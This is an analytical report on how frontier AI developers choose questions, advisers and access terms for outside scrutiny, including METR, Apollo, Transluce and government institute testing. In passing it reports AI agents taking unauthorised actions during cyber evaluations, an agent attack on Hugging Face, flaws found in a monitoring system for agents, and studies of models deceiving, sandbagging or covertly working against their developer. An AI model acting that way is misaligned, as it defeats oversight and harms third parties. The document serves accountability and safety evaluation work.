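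An open call can also help to choose the small group. The developer could ask respondents to find flaws in a model already on the market, and invite the most successful to examine the next one in confidence. Mannes, Soll and Larrick chose their judges this way, and the method could bring in capable people whom nobody at the company had heard of. It would favour people with time to spare, so the developer might have to pay for the work.

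Someone then has to read the large group's comments. One of OpenAI's researchers inferred from participants' comments that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI reports that its automated analysis missed this point. The eight members of the company's council on well-being would be natural readers of such comments. They should write down their own views first, so that reading the same comments does not make their errors more alike. The developer should publish the comments with the summary, after removing personal details, because a small group can leave out whatever it dislikes.

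The small group of advisers can grow when a developer releases a model in stages. Customers in the first stage learn much of what the advisers were keeping secret, so a leak does less damage. The developer can then invite hundreds more people to look for flaws before it opens the model to everyone.

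## Which questions to put to outsiders

A question is worth putting to advisers only if at least one possible answer would change what the developer does. That depends on the stakes and on how often the adviser is right, and the developer can often work it out before asking anyone.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model has a value of −100, releasing a sound one has a value of 10, and delay has a value of 0. Without advice, release has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the developer delays. Now suppose the developer consults an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the model is sound or flawed. The chance that the model is sound and the adviser says so is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The chance that it is flawed and the adviser misses the flaw is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the developer releases the model only when the adviser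 calls it sound, the expected value is 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.2, compared with 0 without advice.

If a sound release gains 50 instead, a developer without advice releases the model and expects a gain of 35. A warning from the same adviser raises the developer's estimate of the chance of a flaw to about 31 per cent, but releasing is still better than delaying. The advice has no value here because the developer releases the model whatever the adviser says.

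| Gain from a sound release | Without advice | If the adviser says "sound" | If the adviser says "flawed" | Value of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Delay, expecting 0 | Delay | Delay | 0 |
| 10 | Delay, expecting 0 | Release | Delay | 5.2 |
| 20 | Release, expecting 8 | Release | Delay | 4.4 |
| 50 | Release, expecting 35 | Release | Release | 0 |

This adviser is worth consulting when the gain from a sound release is between about 3 and 44. The advice is most valuable when the gain is about 11, because the developer would otherwise be undecided. At that point, the advice is worth 6.

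A developer that stands to gain 50 could look for a better adviser. Someone who is right more than about 82 per cent of the time could change its decision, and someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would be worth 4.5. The developer could also consider more options, such as releasing the model only to selected customers. Suppose this limited release would gain 30 if the model is sound and lose 20 if it is flawed. After a warning, it is better than a full release. The original adviser, who knows no more than before, becomes worth 2.8 because the developer can now act on the warning.

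Because a developer does not bear all the harm from a release, it may also see no point in advice that would benefit everyone else. If it expects to bear only 20 of the 100 in damage, a release that gains 10 is still slightly profitable after a warning, so it has no reason to ask for advice. But when all the damage is counted, following the adviser would improve the expected result from −1 to 5.2.

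Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to measure. They mention robust decision-making as one alternative. Analysts use it to plan for climate change and disasters, testing each option against many plausible futures. A developer can do something similar by writing down what it would do after each possible answer to a question, under several assumptions. If it would do the same thing in every case, it should change the question or drop it. A developer that asks anyway may learn something for its next model, or it may only want to say that it consulted someone.

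### Who knows more than the developer

Questions about a release can be sorted into five kinds: technical facts, specialist knowledge, effects on a particular community, trade-offs between values, and timing relative to competitors. The case for consulting outsiders is different for each kind.

Whether a safeguard stops an attack is a question of technical fact. The developer knows best how it built the safeguard, but people who attack models for practice or prizes may know more ways to get around it. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in 2025 that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The companies had already released these models, so the results could inform only later releases.

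Specialist knowledge is spread over more people than any company employs. OpenAI reported that its model had resolved problems "across most areas of mathematics", and neither its mathematicians nor AGMAI's nine members can know the literature in all of those areas. A developer gets more from specialists if it asks each of them questions within their speciality, such as whether anyone has already proved a given theorem.

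People can know how a release would affect them without knowing much about AI. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), the Leiden Declaration includes the principle that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI in their research. Doctoral students and junior researchers could tell a company whether they would feel free to refuse once their competitors for jobs were using it. They are a more reliable guide to this than a Fields medallist with a permanent post, even though the medallist knows more mathematics.

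Nobody has expert knowledge of how much risk a benefit is worth. The United Kingdom's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An engineer can estimate a plant's risk, but engineering does not determine where the limits should be. Ziosi and colleagues note that the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation, whereas each frontier AI developer sets its own limits. They cite proposals for the public to inform such limits, for example through panels of people from different affected groups. Outsiders have a claim to be heard on these questions because they will bear some of the risk. OpenAI and its advisers disagreed about whether a chatbot should offer adults erotic conversation, which is partly a question of how much risk is acceptable.

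Few outsiders can help with questions of timing, because these depend on what rivals are about to do. A government institute that tests several companies' models may know how they compare, but confidentiality would probably limit what it could share. Companies therefore act on rumours, as OpenAI did when it took up the Clay Institute's prize problems.

Fear of a rival can also make advice on safety useless. In the example with a gain of 10, a developer that expects to lose 24 or more in business from a delay will release the model even after a warning. It would do better to find out first whether the rival is really about to launch, because that determines whether advice about the flaw can change its decision.

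Many questions that developers ask call for more than one kind of judgement. To answer "Is the model safe enough?", an adviser must judge how likely harm is and how much harm is tolerable. A specialist may be able to estimate the likelihood, but has only one opinion among many on what is tolerable. If the adviser just answers "no", the developer cannot tell whether the adviser expects more harm than it does or is less willing to accept it. Asking for the two judgements separately solves this problem but creates another when there are several advisers.

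### How the wording can decide the result

Suppose a developer thinks it should release a model only if the safeguards hold and the benefits are large. It asks three advisers whether each condition is met and whether it should release the model.

| | The safeguards hold | The benefits are large | Release the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser B | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser C | No | Yes | No |
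| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, and together these judgments imply that the developer should release the model, yet a majority rejects release. None of the advisers has reasoned badly. B thinks the benefits are too small, and C distrusts the safeguards.

List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already described how it arises in courts. For example, three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If their opinions follow the pattern in the table, the defendant loses when the court counts votes on each of the two issues but wins when it counts votes on liability.

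With three conditions, a majority can accept each condition while everyone rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should buy it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If each of three workers doubts a different condition, each condition wins two to one, but all three workers vote against the purchase.

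The conflict can be fairly common. If each adviser independently has a 70 per cent chance of accepting each of two conditions, the chance of accepting both is only 49 per cent. In this case, consulting more people makes the majorities more likely to contradict one another, with the chance rising from about 13 per cent in a group of three to about 34 per cent in a group of nine.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can guarantee a complete and logically consistent set of group answers, including everything that follows from them, if it meets three conditions. It must accept any combination of opinions that are rational for each individual, give every member equal weight, and treat every question in the same way. A group can escape only by giving something up:

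- Its members can discuss the matter until their opinions are less divided. If an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no on the other, majority voting gives consistent answers. They are the answers of the member in the middle.
- It can let one member settle contradictions, at the cost of equal weight.
- It can vote only on the conditions and accept whatever follows, at the cost of ignoring a majority against the conclusion.
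- It can require a larger majority and leave some questions unanswered. With two conditions and a conclusion, every answer needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means at least seven in a group of nine.

A developer that only wants advice does not need a single verdict from the group, because it makes the decision itself. But it can build support for the decision it prefers by choosing which votes to collect. A developer keen to launch could ask only about the two conditions and truthfully report that most advisers trust the safeguards and most expect large benefits. A developer that wanted an excuse to wait could ask the same advisers only about release and truthfully report that most oppose it.

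Advisers can guard against this by insisting that each of them answer every question and that the developer publish all the answers. The full table is also more useful to the developer because it shows that better safeguards could win over C and produce a majority for release, though B would still object. A developer that asks the group for one agreed statement may never learn this.

The choice of comparison can also affect the answer. Ziosi and colleagues describe how frontier developers increasingly assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If an adviser accepts a 10 per cent increase over the previous model each time, the risk after ten models is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. An adviser asked only whether each model is much riskier than the last would have no reason to object. The developer should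 also ask how large the risk is in absolute terms, or at least keep the same baseline from one release to the next.

### Who sets the agenda

Whoever chooses the questions for advisers has power over the result, even if they report every answer accurately. WAM reported that OpenAI promised mathematicians "a voice in how we move forward" when it announced its cooperation with AGMAI. But OpenAI had excluded the pace of its own mathematical research from the advice it wanted.

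AGMAI set itself a broader remit, to advise AI companies on their interactions with mathematical research and the mathematical community, which could easily include how fast a company produces results. Its page lists OpenAI's release only as the group's "current task", so the group did not have to treat it as the whole of its work. Hairer also mentions the freedom to consult anyone, which matters because advisers who talk to colleagues hear about problems that the company has not raised.

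Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits of AI systems which found that developers partly controlled many supposedly external assessments. The developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and in some cases could veto the publication of negative results. Other research they cite suggests that such conditions favour quick, quantitative methods over slower investigations of how people use a system.

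Quick tests can miss serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times over several months of conversations, which were examined after he died by suicide in April 2025. An assessor asked whether a model answers single messages safely would not examine months of conversation, and might answer correctly but still give the developer false reassurance about the product.

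Some questions are missing from most developers' plans, so outsiders are unlikely to be asked them. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies focus their safety frameworks on what a model can do, such as help with biological weapons, and on tendencies such as hiding its abilities during tests. The companies give less attention to how the model will be connected to other software and who will use it. They also tend to assess each danger separately, without saying how they decide whether the combined danger is acceptable.

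Outsiders also know little about how developers decide to use their most advanced systems internally, which often happens before anyone outside the company has access. Advisers asked about a public launch may therefore be reviewing a model that the company has already been using for months. If the main danger lies in what the model can do inside the company's own network, their advice comes too late to affect it.

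### What practitioners report

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what official guidance expects from consultation with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UNESCO and Amnesty International. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, asking most questions about a specific system to avoid general statements of good intentions, and interviewed ten of the respondents for about an hour each.

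The organisations and the practitioners had different reasons for consulting people. In their guidance, 26 of the 29 organisations recommended consultation as a way to give affected people more power over decisions, and 22 as a way to anticipate risks. Among the practitioners, 58 per cent wanted to understand people's needs, 48 per cent to make the product easier to use and 41 per cent to make it fit customers' expectations. Only 11 per cent chose giving affected people a say. Legal requirements motivated 28 per cent, who on average ranked them second in importance among their reasons.

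Fifty-eight per cent of practitioners reported involving typical users of their products, but only 23 per cent reported involving experts in the field of application. About a third said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 per cent involved any such people. Twenty-eight per cent said that it affected the general public, but only 4 per cent involved members of the public.

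Kallina and colleagues tested whether companies were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. Their percentages imply that three of the 37 practitioners who expected an effect on the public had involved the public, compared with two of the other 93. These numbers are too small to rule out a real difference, but 34 of the 37 who expected an effect had not involved the public.

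Companies mostly consulted outsiders late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42 per cent) and usability tests (41 per cent), which companies usually run after settling a product's main features. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with its users or other affected people. Nearly all described an objective that came from their own management or a client's, and only three had used outside opinions to check whether it was worth pursuing. Kallina and colleagues cite research which found that most problems with machine-learning systems in clinics arose because the systems did not suit clinicians' needs and ways of working.

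People with commercial or legal duties usually decided which outsiders to consult and on what. Of the practitioners asked who made these decisions, 44 per cent named the development team, 35 per cent top executives, 35 per cent the legal department and only 14 per cent someone responsible for ethics. Eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between what outsiders might say and the company's commercial interests, and seven saw conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

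These figures are not specific to frontier developers. The practitioners worked for all kinds of companies, most of the systems were for use inside organisations, and 84 per cent of the sample lived in Europe. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 through a platform for paid survey participants, with an invitation that used the term "stakeholder involvement". They suspect that the term attracted people who care about such involvement, in which case the average company probably consults even less. Frontier developers have more money and public attention, and some have set up advisory councils that few ordinary software companies would need. But their staff face similar incentives when they decide what to ask outsiders.

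The survey also offers weak evidence that rules can change what companies ask outsiders to do. In regulated industries, 17 per cent of practitioners reported involving an outside party to assess risks, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere. The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on about ten practitioners in regulated industries and one elsewhere. Regulated industries may also be more dangerous, in which case companies there would want outside assessors even without the rules. Involvement of the general public was equally rare in both groups.

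### The case for a narrow question, and against it

Narrow questions keep advisers within their competence. A psychiatrist can draw on years of practice to say how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user, but has no special knowledge of whether the company should release the underlying model. People would still give the psychiatrist's opinion on the release weight because of the title "Dr".

Narrow questions save time. AGMAI could hardly have produced a considered view of AI in mathematics as a whole in the eight days before it published its recommendations. Broad assessments also easily become vague. Ziosi and colleagues report that existing frameworks for assessing AI's effects on people name dimensions such as well-being, fairness and privacy but define them so loosely that organisations struggle to decide which to use and how.

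A clear answer to a narrow question is harder to ignore than general advice. If a developer announces that it will delay a launch when outside testers defeat a safeguard in more than 5 per cent of attempts, everyone can see that a result of 8 per cent requires a delay. A developer that receives thirty pages of general reflections can adopt only the ones it likes. People who distrust developers therefore have their own reasons to favour narrow questions.

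The main objection to narrow questions is that they assume answers to larger ones. Asking clinicians what safeguards to put on a companion chatbot for teenagers assumes that the company should offer one. Asking mathematicians how to publish results assumes that the company should have produced them in secret. Outsiders and the developer often disagree most about the larger question, which gives the developer a motive to leave it out. Advisers who answer only the smaller question may appear to have accepted the developer's answer to the larger one.

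Dividing a release into narrow questions can also hide its total risk. Suppose ten specialists each examine a different danger, and each finds a 2 per cent chance of serious harm, which the developer considers acceptable. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 18 per cent. All ten may have done their work perfectly, but nobody asked them to estimate the combined risk.

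The rule about changing the decision doesn't settle the dispute, because a developer can apply it only to questions it has already thought of. Developers that choose every question themselves will therefore tend to receive advice on problems they already understand.

On balance, a developer should ask for definite answers to a few narrow questions and leave its advisers free to add others. If the group is small, the additions don't take long to read. A page from each of nine people takes less than an hour. The developer should also state publicly which subjects it has excluded, as OpenAI did with the pace of its research. Readers then know not to take the advisers' silence on those subjects as consent, and the advisers can decide whether to take part on those terms.

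The timing of a question matters as much as its breadth. Broad questions belong at the beginning, while the developer can still abandon or redesign the product. In the week of the launch, an answer to a broad question would rarely change what the developer does, although a report of one failing safeguard still might.

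## What advisers are allowed to see, and how long they have

Advisers can't answer even a good question without seeing the evidence. AGMAI's mathematicians could read finished proofs, but an adviser on a model's release needs the model itself, often in versions the public never gets, and records that only the developer holds. The developer decides how much of this to share, for how many days, and what the adviser can say about it afterwards.

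### What outside scrutiny needs

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, set out six requirements for outside scrutiny, which they abbreviate as ASPIRE:

- **Access:** assessors can use the model, including versions that the developer does not sell, and can see how the developer built it and how people use it.
- **Searching attitude:** they look for unknown problems instead of working through a fixed list of tests, because a developer can prepare for a list. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them.
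- **Proportionality:** more capable, more novel and more widely used models get more scrutiny.
- **Independence:** the developer gives up some control over who the assessors are, how they are paid, what they examine, what they can see and what happens to their results.
- **Resources:** they have enough time, money and computing power.
- **Expertise:** the assessors between them know enough about each danger, which no single team does.

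Access and independence are hard to separate. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever controls access can in effect veto any scrutiny. A developer that promises not to interfere with an assessor's conclusions can still determine them by choosing which files the assessor can open.

Advisers need both time and broad access to find rare failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20,000 records of a model's behaviour shows a serious failure, and that a person can read 100 records a day. Three people with six days can read 1,800 records, which gives them about a 9 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Six people with 80 working days can read 48,000 and have about a 91 per cent chance. These figures assume that they can sample from everything the developer holds. If the developer picks the records and leaves out the projects where the failures happen, extra days won't help.

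Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further and propose audits of the whole company. Auditors would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, records of decisions and how the company allocates computing power. The proposal sets out four levels of audit, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each higher level. The first level matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to soon reach the second, which requires more non-public information and an assessment of risks across the company. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level. Some of the many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from the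 proposal.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted outsiders to scrutinize the frontier models of 2023 for at least six months before release, and riskier models for longer. Brundage and colleagues, however, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Testers who spend a long time on an early version may learn little about the version that the company releases. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose combining periodic deep assessments with automated monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

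### OpenAI's three forms of outside testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outside testers. In an independent evaluation, an organisation applies its own methods to a model before release and draws its own conclusion about a danger. In a review of methods, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran a test and recommend improvements. OpenAI uses these reviews for tests that few organisations outside the large laboratories could run. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and rate how helpful it is.

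OpenAI's range of external testers is wide by the industry's standards. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the company first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing".

OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. The table lists its examples and one from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which covers tests by the American and British government institutes.

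| Product | What outsiders did | Effect that OpenAI reports | Confirmation from the outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Several organisations tested its autonomy, its tendency to deceive, and its abilities in biology and cyber attack | The results supplemented OpenAI's own tests | METR published its evaluation |
| gpt-oss, a model with published weights | Assessors reviewed OpenAI's method of estimating the worst that criminals could do with it | OpenAI changed the method and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected | METR published its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up |
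| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Specialists rated how much the models could help a novice in biology | The ratings became part of the assessment before release | OpenAI does not name the specialists |
| ChatGPT Agent | The American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws | OpenAI improved the product's security | The account is OpenAI's own |

OpenAI did not delay, restrict or cancel a release on outside advice in any of these cases. The best-confirmed effect was on a test of gpt-oss. That could still have been important, because a developer cannot recall published weights and a better test might have shown that it should not publish them. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its team attacked the product after OpenAI had released it, so its advice improved a product already in use.

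According to contract excerpts OpenAI has published, testers need its written approval before they publish anything. Whatever they produce with an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information under the contract, and so are the contract's terms. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, whatever they find, and some decline.

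The same rules applied in June 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. Under such a contract, an assessor can tell the developer everything but can tell the public only what the developer permits. This may be enough if the developer wants to make a better decision, but it prevents the assessor from pressuring a developer that ignores the advice.

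### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

A developer can also give outsiders access to one model and refuse it for the next. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, described concern within the government and the institute.

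Mythos 5.1 is the restricted version of a model that Anthropic also sells to the public as Claude Fable 5.1. It lets vetted researchers do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that the public version blocks. The institute had worked closely with Anthropic before. In 2025 government researchers received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and Anthropic changed its defences because of their findings.

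Ticong reports no stated reason for the refusal. One partial explanation is that Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations in the United States. However, the company had restricted its predecessor, Mythos 5, in the same way after a review by the American government, and the British institute still tested that model.

The other explanation is that Anthropic held back its next model because it was tightening its rules for tests like the institute's. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber evaluations, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. This could plausibly explain the timing, but Anthropic has not publicly said that it was the reason.

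The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. Neither side disclosed whether British researchers would receive the model later, and Anthropic said only that it was working to expand access. If they received it after the launch, they could still find flaws, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before any customer used the model.

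### The September pledges, and Anthropic's terms

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, as thezvi recounts. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

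Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions. Evaluators must be expert and independent, so they cannot own shares in the company.

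Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that METR can describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

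METR was the only organisation with these rights. Anthropic has three tiers of independent evaluator. Those in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though METR has no regulator's powers behind it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He thinks that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents. His objection is a good reason not to infer anything from METR's silence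 on a subject, but a weaker reason to doubt the problems it does find.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The first large test of redaction at Anthropic came from a separate METR project that began before the embedded programme. METR used staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR does not accept payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

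METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk.

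Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about. This is a serious argument, and it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, as McCandlish acknowledged. Outsiders who haven't seen the evidence cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

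Earlier redactions had done less harm. In 2025 METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and found the company's redactions justified on balance. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it says otherwise, none of the four companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Redaction matters more when a report covers how a company improves its models, because the evidence of danger is then also a trade secret.

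Readers of the November report have to trust METR on points where they would normally check the evidence. They have some reason to, because METR has publicly contradicted a company it depended on for access. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, and Anthropic gave it some unpublished material for the review. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the argument.

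Even a heavily redacted report can have consequences. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. For this purpose, METR's conclusion was more useful than the missing evidence, because anyone could compare the conclusion with Anthropic's written policy.

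### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had tried giving outside researchers closer access in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their devices never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

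In that pilot, the researchers could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Under such a restriction, readers may mistake a report with its worst findings removed for a report on a company with few problems. If assessors can announce that a company removed something important, readers can ask why and think less of the company if it has no good answer.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as versions of models from different points in training, source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The table compares the published terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

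| Assessor | Task | Staff it can speak to | What it can publish | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages all staff to share information | Its own assessments, without approval | Customer data, privileged material, some details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice; four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
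| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment is under discussion | Not specified | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining the inside of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; limits not specified | What it learns as the work proceeds | Confidential information |

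Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from hearsay, but it may also discourage employees from talking, because a request for confirmation could reveal who spoke.

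Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most explicit about its limits. From early December, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each team member. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce is taking no payment. It will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, and can say publicly if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

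Because Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, the public will not see the findings that would matter most for a coming release. If Transluce discovers a problem in a model that OpenAI plans to launch in the spring, it cannot tell the public before then. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. This may be more useful than publication, because the committee has held up releases. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which follows OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair testified that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and that its requests for more information had also delayed releases. Under OpenAI's ordinary rules, outside experts have a less direct route, advising an internal group that advises the chief executive.

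### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics argue that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing". An assessor that sees only documents can answer the questions it started with, but may never learn what else it should have asked.

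The assessors' tasks are also narrow. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. Goodfire's work is mostly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks like a contractor's.

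Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was sharing information with outside collaborators. The three may have a grievance, but they also know better than most people how OpenAI treats its assessors. The dismissals may also make remaining employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

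OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking its safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

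Companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. Even honest evaluators could expose secrets if they were hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

The critics are right that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap, because Altman had promised to match what a company's own employees can see, a standard every company already has, and Anthropic had come close to it a month earlier. The agreements may still produce good advice. Apollo can judge whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people without reading everyone's messages, provided OpenAI gives it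 the relevant records. But under these terms, it can't find out which records exist without OpenAI's help.

### How many days testers get

Few public figures exist on testing time before launches. GPT-4 had six months of evaluation before its release in 2023, according to Anderljung and colleagues, though outsiders may have taken part for only some of that time. METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, according to METR's Lucas Sato. OpenAI launched the model on 7 August, six days later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives the launch date as the date of METR's public evaluation, so outsiders could not use that evaluation to argue for a delay.

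People investigating incidents have also had little time. Three researchers examined the Hugging Face attack for METR and another non-profit. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, the researchers initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

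Recent assessments have been longer, but most of them are not tied to a launch.

| Assessment | Time | Tied to a launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, evaluation before release | 6 months | Yes |
| GPT-5, from METR's interim report to the launch | 6 days | Yes |
| METR's joint exercise with four companies | 4 weeks | No |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | 3 weeks | No |
| The Hugging Face investigation | 6 days on site | No |
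| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks of data | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI (planned) | 6 weeks | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (planned) | 4 months | No |

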